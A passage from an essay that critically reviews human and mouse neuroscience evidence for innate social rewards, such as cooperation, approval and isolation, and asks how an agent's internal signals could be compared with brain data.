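The women gave two reasons for liking the $3 outcome less: they felt guilty about profiting at their partner's expense, and they thought the partner would probably retaliate, which would cost them money later. Only the guilt suggests a social reward. Worrying about retaliation made financial sense because mutual cooperation tended to continue. When the partner was free to choose, another round of mutual cooperation followed 79% of the time. Based on the published frequencies of all four outcomes, a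 woman could expect to earn about $1.95 in the round after mutual cooperation, close to the $2 she had just earned.

Women with a stronger striatal response were also more likely to sustain mutual cooperation for several rounds in a row (a correlation of 0.70 among the 17 women in the second experiment). Rilling and colleagues had predicted this, assuming that people who enjoy cooperating keep doing it. But a woman whose partner kept cooperating also had better reason to expect more money. The size of the correlation is also uncertain because it comes from the most active voxel in a small sample.

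The striatum also responded to outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Among 61 games in which all four outcomes occurred, its largest response was to mutual cooperation in 30 and to mutual defection in 19. Guessing that the outcome with the largest response was mutual cooperation would therefore have been right about half the time, compared with a quarter by chance. Mutual defection is unfriendly and pays poorly, but a player who has defected may be relieved that her partner didn't get to exploit her.

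### Attempts to remove the money

One way to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of money is to pay people the same amount without a partner. In a control task, the women in the first experiment picked one of four squares and received $0, $1, $2 or $3 at random. The striatum and orbitofrontal cortex responded more to $2 from mutual cooperation than to $2 from this task.

Although the two payments were equal, the one for mutual cooperation was better financial news. A woman who had cooperated could get only $2 or nothing, so $2 was the best possible result, while in the control task she might have received $3. After mutual cooperation, she could also expect about $1.95 in the next round, compared with an average of $1.50 in the control task whatever had just happened. These differences alone could have made a brain area that tracked how good the financial news was respond more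 to cooperation.

In the second experiment, a computer program made the partner's choices in every game, but the women believed that two of their three partners were people they had just met. They cooperated less when they knew they were playing a program, although its strategy was the same. Mutual cooperation activated the striatum only when they believed their partner was human.

The review *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types of Pro-social Behavior* presents this as a difference between human and computer partners. The original evidence is weaker. The response to human partners passed the statistical threshold and the response to the computer did not, but that doesn't show that the two responses differ. There were also fewer rounds of mutual cooperation with the computer, which would have made a response to it harder to detect.

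When people play only one round with each partner, they can't expect to earn more from that partner later. In a follow-up, *Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways* (2004), 19 people played a series of such games. Activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose when a partner returned their cooperation and fell when a partner did not. The paper interprets these changes as reward prediction errors that help people learn whom to trust. Such errors need not be social, because people also earn more when a partner returns their cooperation than when the partner exploits it. A lottery with the same two payments could produce the same rise and fall.

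In *The Neural Responses to Social Cooperation in Gain and Loss Context*, twenty-five women played one-round games, sometimes to win money and sometimes only to limit a loss. In both cases, they felt better about mutual cooperation than about other outcomes, and the orbitofrontal cortex responded to it. The ventral striatum responded to mutual cooperation only when there was money to win.

The table compares the results of the 2002 and gain-and-loss experiments with those expected from a brain region that responds to the social side of cooperation.

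| Mutual cooperation | Expected of a social reward | Ventral striatum | Orbitofrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a supposed human | yes | yes | yes |
| With a known computer program | no | no | yes |
| When players win money | yes | yes | yes |
| When players lose money | yes | no | yes |

Neither region shows the expected pattern. The orbitofrontal response to the computer was weak in the first experiment, and players might treat the computer as a kind of partner because it reacts to their choices. The missing striatal responses could also be false negatives. Still, a designer who wanted an agent's "social reward" to match one of these regions would have to set aside a result that doesn't fit.

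Cooperation can also activate the striatum outside money games. *Working Together May Be Better* (Krill and Platek, 2012) scanned people as they completed a maze alone or with a partner. The left caudate and putamen were more active when people worked together, and the paper concluded that cooperation is inherently rewarding. But the striatum also helps start actions, and this could explain the result, since steering through a maze with a partner takes different actions from steering alone.

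### Receiving and giving

People might enjoy being treated well without enjoying treating others well. According to the "warm glow" theory, giving feels good even when the giver gets nothing back. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Neural signatures of cooperation enforcement and violation*, tested this against the theory that people cooperate to avoid the bad feeling of an unfair outcome. In their meta-analysis, the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex were consistently active when other people cooperated, but not when the participants themselves did. The insula was active when anyone failed to cooperate, including the participant. Yang and colleagues concluded that people cooperate mainly to avoid negative emotion.

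Both halves of this conclusion are open to doubt. In these games, participants usually gain money when others cooperate and lose or risk money when they cooperate themselves, so reward areas that responded only to money would produce the same result. There may also be no single general response to cooperation, because the areas that responded to fair offers and those that responded to returned trust overlapped in only about 200 cubic millimeters of the caudate, the volume of a cube six millimeters on a side.

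The interpretation of the insula result relies on reverse inference, and the insula is also active in surprise, effort and much else. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, insula and dACC activity correlated with the value of not reciprocating, whether that meant betraying a cooperative partner or forgiving one who had defected. Forgiveness departs from repaying like with like, but there is little reason to expect it to disgust the person who forgives.

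A meta-analysis with more sensitive data did find reward-related activity when people gave. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn (2019), in *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give*, combined 36 studies with 1,150 participants. For most studies, they obtained whole brain maps from the original researchers instead of using lists of activation peaks. They called giving altruistic if the giver could gain nothing from the interaction (such as donating to charity or paying to spare someone an electric shock) and strategic if the giver might benefit (as in the Prisoner's Dilemma).

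Strategic and altruistic giving both activated overlapping reward areas more than selfish choices did. Strategic giving produced more activity in the striatum than altruistic giving, as expected if part of the striatal response is a prediction of gain. Altruistic giving produced more activity in the subgenual cingulate, below the front of the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. That activity isn't clear evidence of a warm glow either, because the ventral cingulate, which includes this area, also responds when people are left out of Cyberball.

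Even within the striatum, the results for altruistic giving differed by region. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active when people gave, while the putamen and right caudate were more active when they were selfish. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fell below its resting level during both kinds of choice, but fell less during altruistic ones. An agent whose signal rose above its resting level whenever it gave would match the difference between altruistic and selfish choices but not the drop below rest.

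*Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward*, a meta-analysis, found no brain area common to prosocial behavior and reward. Reward produced more activity in the caudate, and prosocial behavior produced more in an area labeled as the insula. However, that area's coordinates are near the outer surface of the brain, well outside the insula. A lack of overlap between two sets of peaks is also weak evidence that the two share no area, particularly when brain maps show some overlap.

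#### Giving without a choice

The most useful experiment on giving removed the participant's financial gain and, in some transfers, her choice. William Harbaugh and colleagues reported in 2007 that they gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains as money moved from their accounts to a food bank. Some transfers were voluntary and others were mandatory, like a tax. Mandatory transfers still activated reward areas, though less than voluntary ones did. Women whose reward areas responded more to the food bank's gains gave more when they had a choice.

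A woman who pays a tax gains no money and can't take credit for her generosity. The response to mandatory transfers is therefore better evidence that people value a benefit to others than any result from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The additional response to voluntary transfers could be a warm glow from giving, but it could also come from making a decision. Neither result shows where the value came from, since these women had presumably spent years hearing that feeding hungry people is good.

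Caring about who benefits can also have little connection with how much people cooperate. In *Happy for Us not Them*, adolescents' nucleus accumbens responded more when they won money for a parent than for a stranger. This fits Byrnes's friend-or-enemy parameter, which requires the reward to depend on the relationship. But neither the brain response nor the reported pleasure predicted how much the participants cooperated in two economic games. A designer who matched an agent's signal to the nucleus accumbens could not assume that the agent would cooperate as much as people do.

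### Is approval like money?

Approval can be easier to separate from payment than cooperation is, because strangers can praise someone they will never meet. In a 2008 study by Keise Izuma and colleagues, participants played a simple gambling task for money in one session and saw what strangers supposedly thought of them in another. Learning that others had a good impression of them activated the striatum, including areas that also responded to winning money.

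Overlapping activity doesn't show that the brain encodes praise and money in the same way, a limit that also applied to the research on observed pain. In 2017, Wake and Izuma reanalyzed the 2008 scans to compare the patterns of activity within the striatum. They found similar patterns for praise and money in the left caudate and in the nucleus accumbens on both sides, and concluded that the same neurons process both rewards. The scans can't establish that, because they don't show individual neurons. The 2017 result is also a closer look at the original data rather than a replication.

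The reanalysis also found that the pattern for receiving high praise resembled the pattern for seeing someone else get little praise. Wake and Izuma suggest that the second pattern may reflect schadenfreude. That would fit Byrnes's model, in which approval and an enemy's misfortune both lead to the same kind of reward. But the participants had no particular reason to regard the other people as enemies, and may simply have felt that they had done well by comparison.

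Anticipating a social reward and anticipating money also activate many of the same brain areas. A 2019 meta-analysis by Gu and colleagues compared 21 sets of results for social rewards, such as smiling faces, with 94 for money. The shared areas included the ventral striatum, the anterior insula, the ventral tegmental area (a part of the midbrain that sends dopamine to the striatum) and a region that helps prepare movements. In most of these tasks, people earned the reward by pressing a button quickly, so some of the overlap probably reflects getting ready to press it. The meta-analysis supports the idea that social rewards motivate people through the same brain systems as money, but it doesn't show whether people are born valuing smiles.

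### How much does striatal activity say about reward?

Activity in the striatum is a better sign of reward than activity in the insula is of disgust. In 2010, Ariely and Berns used counts from the BrainMap database to estimate a Bayes factor of about 9 for reward when the ventral striatum is active, compared with Poldrack's figure of only 2.3 for language and Broca's area. The reward estimate does not apply to the striatum as a whole.

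Inferring reward from activity in the striatum also does little to test for social instincts, because both explanations of the cooperation results involve reward. A prediction of future money might activate the striatum almost as often as an innate pleasure in cooperating would. The activity could therefore be good evidence of reward but almost no evidence that the reward was social.

Some findings suggest that learning explains much of the striatal response. *Neural signatures of trust in reciprocity* (2017), a meta-analysis of trust game studies, found that the dorsal striatum was consistently active when people found out what their partner had done in games with several rounds. It attributes this to people learning which partners are trustworthy. An innate social reward could still be among the things they learn to predict.

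Punishment raises the same problem. Poldrack's example of punishing cheats comes from a 2004 experiment by Dominique de Quervain and colleagues, in which people with more activity in the dorsal striatum paid more to punish. That correlation is better evidence that people expected punishing to be satisfying than the activity alone would be, but Zinchenko's meta-analysis of punishment did not find consistent striatal activity.

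A brain signature could be more specific to reward than activity in a single region. In 2023, Speer, Keysers and colleagues trained a reward signature on scans of 39 people who won and lost money. It distinguished wins from losses with 92% accuracy in that task and 73% accuracy in a gambling task with 1,084 other people. It did not respond to differences in disgust. But when people looked at faces, the signature's score rose for both positive and negative expressions. The researchers suggest that it may partly track the wish for information. Smiles and frowns are opposite social outcomes, so a signature that rises for both can't yet be used to test whether an agent finds approval rewarding.

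### An innate reward or a learned prediction?

In 2025, Byrnes gave the name "Approval Reward" to the circuit's response to what friends and admired people seem to feel about oneself. This response is supposed to produce the wish for credit, the pursuit of prestige and much of the tendency to follow norms. When someone brings Zoe good news, Byrnes thinks the messenger finds Zoe's happiness with them rewarding right away. On a rival account, the messenger finds it attractive because Zoe will like them more in future. Byrnes concedes that the two accounts predict more or less the same behavior.

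Byrnes argues that the reward is innate because people want to be liked even when they aren't thinking about the long-term benefits. Byrnes expects a habit to fade if it neither serves a conscious goal nor brings an immediate reward. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that people seek approval only by calculation. It is weaker against the idea that they simply learn to seek it, because approval often comes with other quick rewards. A pleased parent may hug a child or give them a biscuit, which could keep the habit going.

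Approval Reward also makes research on altruistic giving harder to interpret. Byrnes believes that people get a little of this reward whenever they imagine how they look to others, perhaps thousands of times a day. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn note that a warm glow may come from imagining a better reputation with the experimenter or with God. An anonymous donor therefore can't be repaid but may still enjoy imagined approval, and the warm glow might even be that pleasure.

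Finding the reward in the striatum would not favor either account, because *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places most of the learned predictors there and in neighboring structures. Both accounts therefore predict that the striatum will respond to praise, and more strongly to praise from a boss than from a stranger, because the boss's opinion is both more exciting and more profitable.

Differences between people are also hard to interpret. Byrnes proposes that people with low physiological arousal, including many people called sociopaths, have weak social rewards but normal hunger and other drives. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (Rilling, Glenn and colleagues, 2007), 30 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Those with more psychopathic traits defected more often and had weaker orbitofrontal activity when they chose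 to cooperate. This fits a weak innate reward, but their cooperation was also exploited more often during the game, which would lead anyone to expect less from cooperating.

#### A test that would separate them

The two accounts make different predictions if approval stops being profitable. Suppose two friendly partners watch a participant do puzzles and send messages about how well it is going. A computer pays the participant $1 whenever the first partner approves and takes $1 away whenever the second does. The partners don't know about the payments, so the participant has no reason to see the second one as an enemy.

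Suppose that, at the start, approval is worth $0.40 more to the participant than a neutral message. If that value is a prediction, learned because approval has been useful throughout the participant's life, it should change as the participant learns the new payments. If it is an innate reward, it should remain, and the payments should be added to it.

| | Approval that brings $1 | Approval that costs $1 | Average |
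|---|---|---|---|
| Either account, before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Learned prediction only, after training | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Innate reward plus learned payments, after training | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 |

The average response matters because the payments cancel out. If each message moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward what happened, less than 2% of the original prediction would remain after 40 messages from each partner. An average response still near its starting level after that would favor an innate reward, while one that had fallen to zero would favor a learned prediction.

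Each result would still have another explanation. The average could stay high because people keep separate expectations for the laboratory and for life outside it, where approval still brings rewards. It could fall because repeated compliments from the same person become dull, which Byrnes's model allows for by multiplying the reward by arousal. Measuring pupil size would show whether the messages had stopped being exciting, and new partners under the same payment rule could make them exciting again.

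The experimenter could also add a partner whom the participant dislikes and whose approval brings $1. After enough training, the participant should expect the same amount of money from this partner's approval as from that of the friendly partner who brings $1. In Byrnes's model, approval from someone on the participant's side should still be more rewarding than approval from an enemy that pays the same. If this difference persisted when the payments and the participant's arousal were equal, a learned prediction of money could not easily explain it.

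## Do bodily signals and deep-brain recordings come closer to the innate circuits?

Nearly all the brain responses to unfairness, others' pain, exclusion and cooperation come from the cortex and striatum, whereas Byrnes's model places the innate social circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers have tried to get closer to these structures with stronger scanners and with electrodes placed during brain surgery. They have also measured bodily reactions that these structures help produce, such as sweating and changes in heart rate.

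### Why scanners struggle with these structures

The hypothalamus is hard to study with fMRI partly because it is small. Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus*, used a standard outline of it that held 1,019 voxels, each 1.1 millimeters on a side, for a total of about 1.4 cubic centimeters. In the three-millimeter voxels of many older studies, it would fill only about 50. Testing Byrnes's model requires separate signals from cell groups inside the hypothalamus, many of them a few millimeters across or less. In an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2018), *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour*, the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross said that nobody in the human literature talked about the hypothalamus and behavior, partly because it is hard to see with fMRI.

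The brainstem is also hard to image because large arteries pulse against it, and air in the nearby sinuses and throat distorts the image and can erase the signal. *Pontine Functional Connectivity Gradients* (2025) calls it "a worst-case scenario for functional MRI". Even finding the right spot is difficult, because an ordinary anatomical scan shows the brainstem's outline but little of what is inside. Chen, Kasper and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the quality of brainstem ROI registration using structural and diffusion MRI*, aligned 20 people's brainstems with a standard map more accurately by adding scans that show the direction of nerve fibers. None of their scans directly showed one cluster of serotonin neurons, so in one test they measured how much of its supposed location fell inside the neighboring fluid-filled channels, which contain no neurons.

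Bodily reactions also change the fMRI signal, as *MRI methods for the study of central nervous system involvement* (Duyn, 2026) explains. If an insulting offer makes someone hold their breath, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, the brain's blood vessels widen, and the signal can rise in many places without any change in neural activity there. Researchers can record breathing and heartbeat and remove the part of the signal that follows them. But if a brainstem circuit speeds up the heart, the circuit's activity will also follow the heartbeat, and the correction may remove the signal the researchers are looking for.

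#### What stronger scanners have added

Most research scanners have a magnetic field of 3 tesla. A 7-tesla scanner gives a stronger signal, which allows functional scans with voxels of one to two millimeters. Lee and colleagues used a 7-tesla scanner on 104 people at rest and divided the hypothalamus into four parts by grouping voxels whose signals rose and fell together. *Regional hypothalamic resting state connectivity with limbic structures* (2025) examined six regions in 150 people. These divisions are clearly better than treating the hypothalamus as one unit, but they are still far coarser than the hundreds of cell groups that Byrnes expects in the Steering Subsystem. Lee and colleagues found no strong division between the inner and outer hypothalamus, although this division is prominent under a microscope.

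Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, scanned 90 people at 7 tesla and looked for connections that tracing studies had found in animals. Among deep structures, 96% of the expected pairs had correlated activity, though the statistical threshold was lenient. The three exceptions were all links between the hypothalamus and the lower brainstem. One was with the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of neurons that *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes as the brain's main controller of arousal. So even these scans missed some of the connections that matter most to Byrnes's model.

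People at rest aren't reacting to anybody, so these maps can't show what the structures do in a social situation. *Nociceptive Responses and Resting-State Functional Connectivity of the Human Midbrain Tegmentum* (2026) shows that 7-tesla scanners can detect a response to an event. In 22 people, painful heat produced more activity than mild heat in several small brainstem nuclei, including the locus coeruleus. The mild heat came in the first run and the painful heat in the second, so the order may explain part of the difference. Painful heat is also a much stronger stimulus than a low offer.

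A deep brain structure may influence other regions without becoming more active overall. *Thalamocortical orchestration of human theory of mind* (2026) combined 7-tesla scans of 37 people with electrode recordings from eight epilepsy patients. While people thought about what others were thinking, the thalamus showed no local increase in activity, but it rhythmically regulated the default network. If the hypothalamus influences the cortex in a similar way, a standard comparison of brain activity during unfair and fair offers would miss it.

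### Bodily reactions as outputs

The hypothalamus and brainstem help control the nerves to the sweat glands, heart and pupils, so reactions in these organs are partly outputs of the Steering Subsystem. These reactions are easy to measure, but they don't show what triggered them, because in Byrnes's model a learned predictor can cause the same arousal as an innate detector. Duyn describes evidence that psychological stress engages the prefrontal cortex, cingulate and insula, which may start the reaction, while mild physical stress mostly involves deeper regions. Sweating at an unfair offer could therefore reflect either an innate or a learned dislike of unfairness.

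Mascha van 't Wout and colleagues measured skin conductance during the Ultimatum Game in 2006. It was higher for unfair offers than for fair ones, and higher when people went on to reject the offer, but only if they thought the offer came from a person. An agent's arousal signal should show the same difference between human and computer proposers. Skin conductance usually starts to rise one to three seconds after an event and peaks a few seconds later, so the reaction to an offer can overlap with the reaction to one's own decision.

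Unlike measures of arousal, recordings from facial muscles can indicate whether a reaction is pleasant or unpleasant. In 2009, Hanah Chapman and colleagues recorded from the muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose. It contracted when people drank unpleasant liquids, looked at disgusting pictures or received unfair offers, and it contracted more strongly for worse offers. Chapman and colleagues concluded that moral disgust grew out of the older reaction to bad tastes. The recordings are not enough to establish this, because the same muscle contracts in pain and sometimes in anger. They are good evidence that people found the offers unpleasant, but weaker evidence that the offers disgusted them.

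Byrnes's circuit predicts that an enemy's misfortune is rewarding and a friend's is not, even if both are equally exciting. Recordings of facial muscles could test this prediction, which skin conductance can't. Mina Cikara and Susan Fiske reported in 2012 that people's smile muscles were more active when members of an envied group had bad luck than when those members had good luck. However, people can hide or fake a smile, and they often adjust their expressions to whoever is watching.

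The heart briefly slows when something catches a person's attention. Bregtje Gunther Moor and colleagues showed in 2010 that rejection can strengthen this reaction. Their participants looked at photographs of strangers, guessed whether each stranger would like them, and learned the supposed answer. Their hearts slowed most, and took longest to recover, when they had expected to be liked and were not. Surprise alone can't explain this, since unexpected acceptance had a smaller effect. But the experiment doesn't show that the extra slowing is specifically social, because unexpectedly failing a test might produce it too. Takahiro Osumi and Hideki Ohira found in 2009 that the heart slowed more before people refused an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game than before they accepted one.

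Pupil size depends on mental effort as well as arousal, and studies of rejection disagree about the direction of the change. Jennifer Silk and colleagues reported in 2012 that young people's pupils widened more when a peer rejected them than when a peer chose them, but a 2017 Cyberball experiment by Willem Sleegers and colleagues found a weaker pupil reaction to signs of exclusion. Experiments that use pupil size to track arousal also have to keep the screen's brightness constant.

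| Measure | Typical timing | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Starts after 1 to 3 seconds, peaks a few seconds later | Pleasant from unpleasant arousal |
| Nose-wrinkling muscle | Within about a second | Disgust from pain or anger |
| Heart rate | Over the next few beats | Rejection from other unwelcome surprises |
| Pupil size | One to two seconds | Pleasant from unpleasant arousal, or either from effort |

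### A quarter of a second after the offer

EEG mostly records from the cortex, so it gets no closer to the hypothalamus than fMRI does, but it can pick up a reaction before the person has had much time to think. About a quarter of a second after an unfair offer, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp is lower than after a fair one. This dip, called the feedback-related negativity, is the one Heffner and colleagues linked to errors in predicting money. Maarten Boksem and David De Cremer reported in 2010 that this voltage difference was larger in people who cared more about fairness.

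That finding suggests that the dip is related to fairness, but people who care about fairness may also be more surprised when others don't. The dip also appears in gambling tasks with no other players, usually after outcomes that are worse than expected. Some experiments have found it after unexpectedly good outcomes too, which would make it a response to any surprise. Greg Hajcak Proudfit proposed in 2015 that the difference between responses to good and bad outcomes comes mostly from a positive wave that only good outcomes produce. If he is right, the apparent response to unfairness is partly the absence of that wave.

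An experimenter could separate unfairness from surprise by making most offers unfair. A response to surprise should then be larger for the rare fair offers, while a response to unfairness should still be larger for the unfair ones.

Weschke and Niedeggen (2016), in *Target and Non-Target Processing during Oddball and Cyberball*, did something similar for exclusion. Fifteen people played Cyberball and received 33% of the throws in the first round and 17% in the second. Another 15, who thought they were doing a reaction task, saw the same red circle move between the same positions, but with letters in place of the other players' photographs.

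Only the Cyberball group felt much more excluded in the second round. Their average sense of belonging fell from 3.8 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while the other group's fell from 4.1 to 4.0. Yet the brain waves changed similarly in both groups, including the P3, a positive wave that appears about a third of a second after an event and is typically larger for rarer events. Researchers had interpreted changes in the P3 in earlier Cyberball experiments as an alarm signal for exclusion, but Weschke and Niedeggen concluded that the P3 reflects how often people expect the ball.

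With 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so it may have missed a small social effect. Still, the Cyberball players felt left out, and the P3 did not clearly reflect whatever caused that feeling. An agent whose signal matched the human P3 in this game might only be counting throws.

### Recording dopamine and serotonin during surgery

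Brain surgery sometimes lets researchers record directly from deep structures. Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, studied four people with Parkinson's disease who were awake while surgeons implanted electrodes to treat it. The substantia nigra is a midbrain structure whose neurons supply dopamine to the striatum. The researchers lowered a thin carbon fiber into its output region and repeatedly raised and lowered the fiber's voltage, which made nearby molecules react and produce a small current. A neural network trained on solutions of known concentration used this current to estimate dopamine and serotonin levels ten times a second.

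Each patient played the Ultimatum Game during two operations, two to four weeks apart. During each operation, they received 30 offers that they believed came from people and 30 from a computer, all between $1 and $9 out of $20. They accepted 50% of the offers from people and 75% of those from the computer.

Dopamine was higher overall when the patients thought they were playing against people than when they played against the computer. It also rose when an offer was better than the previous one and fell when it was worse, whoever made it. Serotonin showed no such difference between people and the computer, but it rose with the size of the current offer. Neither chemical's overall level differed between refused and accepted offers, so this experiment doesn't identify a signal that makes people refuse.

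The higher dopamine during the human rounds is the most interesting result for a model of social instincts, but novelty could also explain it. Dopamine neurons respond to novelty, and every supposed person had a new face and name, while the computer always had the same picture. A computer with a new picture each round would have been a better control. Because the pot was always $20, a larger offer was also a fairer one, so the responses to offers could reflect money alone. The patients also knew they wouldn't be paid.

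The study had only four patients, and the analysis treated their eight sessions as separate even though each patient contributed two. Parkinson's disease also destroys dopamine neurons. Batten and colleagues reasonably argue that a general dopamine shortage can't explain a difference between two conditions in the same person, but the shortage could still make that difference larger or smaller than in healthy people.

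In *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026) recorded individual neurons in surgical patients. Neurons that were probably dopamine cells tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, more strongly when the proposer was supposedly human. Unlike arousal, this signal distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. Neurons in the neighboring globus pallidus did not show this signal.

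Batten and colleagues had found no such effect of the proposer on dopamine's response to offers, but their sample may have been too small to reveal one. They also compared each offer only with the one before, whereas Davis and colleagues used a model to estimate the patient's norm. The firing of a dopamine cell also isn't the same as the amount of dopamine in the output region.

An fMRI study of healthy people gives some support. *Human substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area involvement* (2017) used small voxels and timed each image to the heartbeat to reduce noise from pulsing arteries. It reported that midbrain activity tracked norm errors during the Ultimatum Game, with separate areas responding to offers above and below the norm.

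None of these recordings comes from the innate social circuit itself. Byrnes thinks that signals from the Steering Subsystem pass through cells at the edge of the ventral tegmental area, next to the substantia nigra, and reach the learned predictors as dopamine. If so, dopamine recordings measure the innate signal where it trains the learning circuits, after the brain has combined it with learned expectations. It would make more sense to compare these recordings with an agent's reward prediction error than with its innate reward.

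### Opioids and rejection

Positron emission tomography (PET), which detects a radioactive tracer, can image the brain's own opioids. In 2013, David Hsu and colleagues used a tracer that binds to opioid receptors. When the brain releases opioids, they occupy some of the receptors, so less tracer can bind. The 18 participants chose attractive dating profiles and were later told in the scanner that those people did not like them back. They knew in advance that the answers were invented, but rejection still made them feel worse.

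Social rejection increased opioid release in the ventral striatum, amygdala, thalamus and periaqueductal gray, a brainstem area that helps control pain. This is some of the best human evidence that rejection affects the brainstem. Because opioids relieve pain, the release probably reduced distress rather than caused it. People who described themselves as more resilient had more release in the amygdala and periaqueductal gray. A designer who matched an agent's "hurt" signal to opioid release might therefore copy the brain's relief response instead of its distress.

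PET averages over tens of minutes, so it can't link the opioid release to a particular rejection. Hsu and colleagues also compared rejection with a neutral baseline, not with other bad news, so the release could be part of a general response to unpleasant events, as Woo and colleagues suggest for the brain's opioids.

### Ten hours alone

The clearest human evidence for a deep social drive comes from depriving people of company. In 2020, Livia Tomova and colleagues had 40 people spend ten hours alone in a room without their phones and, on another day, ten hours without food. After each session, the participants looked at pictures of food, of people socializing and of flowers while an fMRI scanner measured activity in their midbrain.

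The substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area responded more to food after fasting and more to social pictures after isolation. People who said they craved company more had stronger responses to the social pictures. A classifier trained to recognize the midbrain's response to food in hungry people also recognized the midbrain's response to social pictures in isolated people. The cortex and striatum responded differently to the two cravings.

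This is better evidence of a drive than a response to smiling faces would be, because the pictures stayed the same while deprivation changed the need. The interpretation is plausible because the midbrain activity was linked with reported craving. The activity alone would not show craving, since Limbrick‐Oldfield, Leech and colleagues (2018), in *Financial gain‐ and loss‐related BOLD signals in the human ventral tegmental area*, found that the same areas respond to both winning and losing money. But the participants had also gone without their phones, so some of what they craved may have been entertainment. Ten hours in company without phones would have been a useful comparison.

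### Cells for social need in mice

In mice, researchers can reach the hypothalamus itself. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, identified two groups of neurons that seem to regulate the need for company much as other hypothalamic cells regulate hunger. Their experiments, first described in a 2023 preprint, used female mice separated from their siblings for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent sniffing, grooming and crawling under its sibling when they met again.

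The medial preoptic nucleus of mice contains "isolation" neurons, which became active when a mouse was alone and fell silent when another mouse arrived, and "reunion" neurons, which did the opposite. Reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons and probably inhibit them. Restraint and lack of food did not activate isolation neurons, so these neurons don't simply signal stress or need in general.

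The researchers then switched the cells on and off with light. Activating isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact, and mice avoided the place where the neurons were activated. Silencing these neurons reduced the rush to socialize after isolation. Activating reunion neurons also reduced that rush, and mice preferred the place where this activation happened. These effects are much stronger evidence of function than a match in activity. However, silencing reunion neurons did not make isolated mice more sociable, perhaps because the method missed some of the cells. Gross also cautions that current tools are crude because they switch all the targeted cells on or off together instead of adjusting their normal activity.

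Touch was the main signal of company. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but not touch them, behaved afterwards as if they had been completely alone. Running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth silenced more than 90% of isolation neurons and activated about 35% of reunion neurons. Isolated mice were less eager for company after 30 trips through the cloth tunnel, but not after trips through a bare plastic one.

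The location fits Byrnes's model well, since Byrnes had guessed that the social attention reflex might be in one of the cell groups of the medial preoptic hypothalamus. But the cells don't do what the compassion and spite circuit requires, because that circuit responds to what another individual seems to feel, and a cloth tunnel has no feelings. The mouse result supports the broader claim that the hypothalamus contains innate social drives. It also suggests a drive that Byrnes's formula leaves out, which grows with time spent alone whether or not anyone nearby is a friend. An agent with only this drive would want contact but wouldn't necessarily care how anyone else felt.

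*Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (Dulac, 2025), a review by the leader of the mouse research, argues that evidence from humans and animals suggests that social contact is a regulated need. Tomova's experiment supports this for behavior and craving. In mice, reunion neurons also send many fibers to the ventral tegmental area, so the human midbrain response could depend on a similar circuit. Nobody has shown that people have the same cells. Steve Chang, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, says in The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* that whether they do "remains to be seen", though many other hypothalamic functions are similar in mice and humans.

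This drive varies even among mice. Liu and colleagues tested six strains, and one showed a very strong need for company after isolation, while others showed little or none. They left out males because mating and aggression would have complicated the results. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* that the effect of isolation depends on sex and context.

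Finding the human equivalent with a scanner would be hard. According to Lee and colleagues, the cell groups of the human hypothalamus have blurrier borders than those of other mammals, and the whole structure can be tilted by up to 45 degrees compared with theirs. A location in a mouse atlas therefore doesn't map directly onto the human brain. In mice, isolation and reunion neurons also share one small nucleus. If people have both types, a single voxel could contain cells that become active when a friend arrives and cells that fall silent, and the scanner would record only their combined effect on blood flow. The input to these cells must also be at least partly different in people, since a phone call can relieve a person's loneliness, whereas hearing and smelling a sibling did not satisfy these mice.

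## How would an agent's internal signals be compared with a brain's?

Suppose a designer builds an agent that plays the Ultimatum Game, and a laboratory scans people playing the same game. The agent's record lists its internal variables on every trial, and the human record lists the activity of thousands of voxels, but nothing pairs individual variables with individual voxels. Researchers have two standard ways to compare such records.

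One method is regression. With a single variable, this is the model-based fMRI that Xiang and colleagues used to look for norm prediction errors. With many variables, the researcher runs the agent through the offers that the people received and converts each variable into the blood-oxygen signal it would produce. For each voxel, a computer finds the weighted sum of variables that best fits the activity on most of the trials, then uses those weights to predict the activity on the rest. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity. As with brain signatures, holding trials back is essential, because 100 variables can fit a voxel's response to 60 offers perfectly even if the variables are random numbers.

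The free choice of weights is also the method's main weakness. An agent might have a variable for the size of the offer that does not affect its refusals, and the regression could still give that variable a large weight. The score therefore does not reflect how the agent uses its variables. Weights can also be negative, so a variable that rises when an offer is good for the agent can predict a voxel that is active when people are upset.

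### Comparing two tables of differences

The other method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), needs no weights. As *Representational geometry* explains, RSA avoids having to match voxels with a model's variables. The researcher measures how much the brain's activity patterns differ between each pair of conditions, then does the same for the agent's internal signals. This gives two tables of the same size, and the score is the correlation between them.

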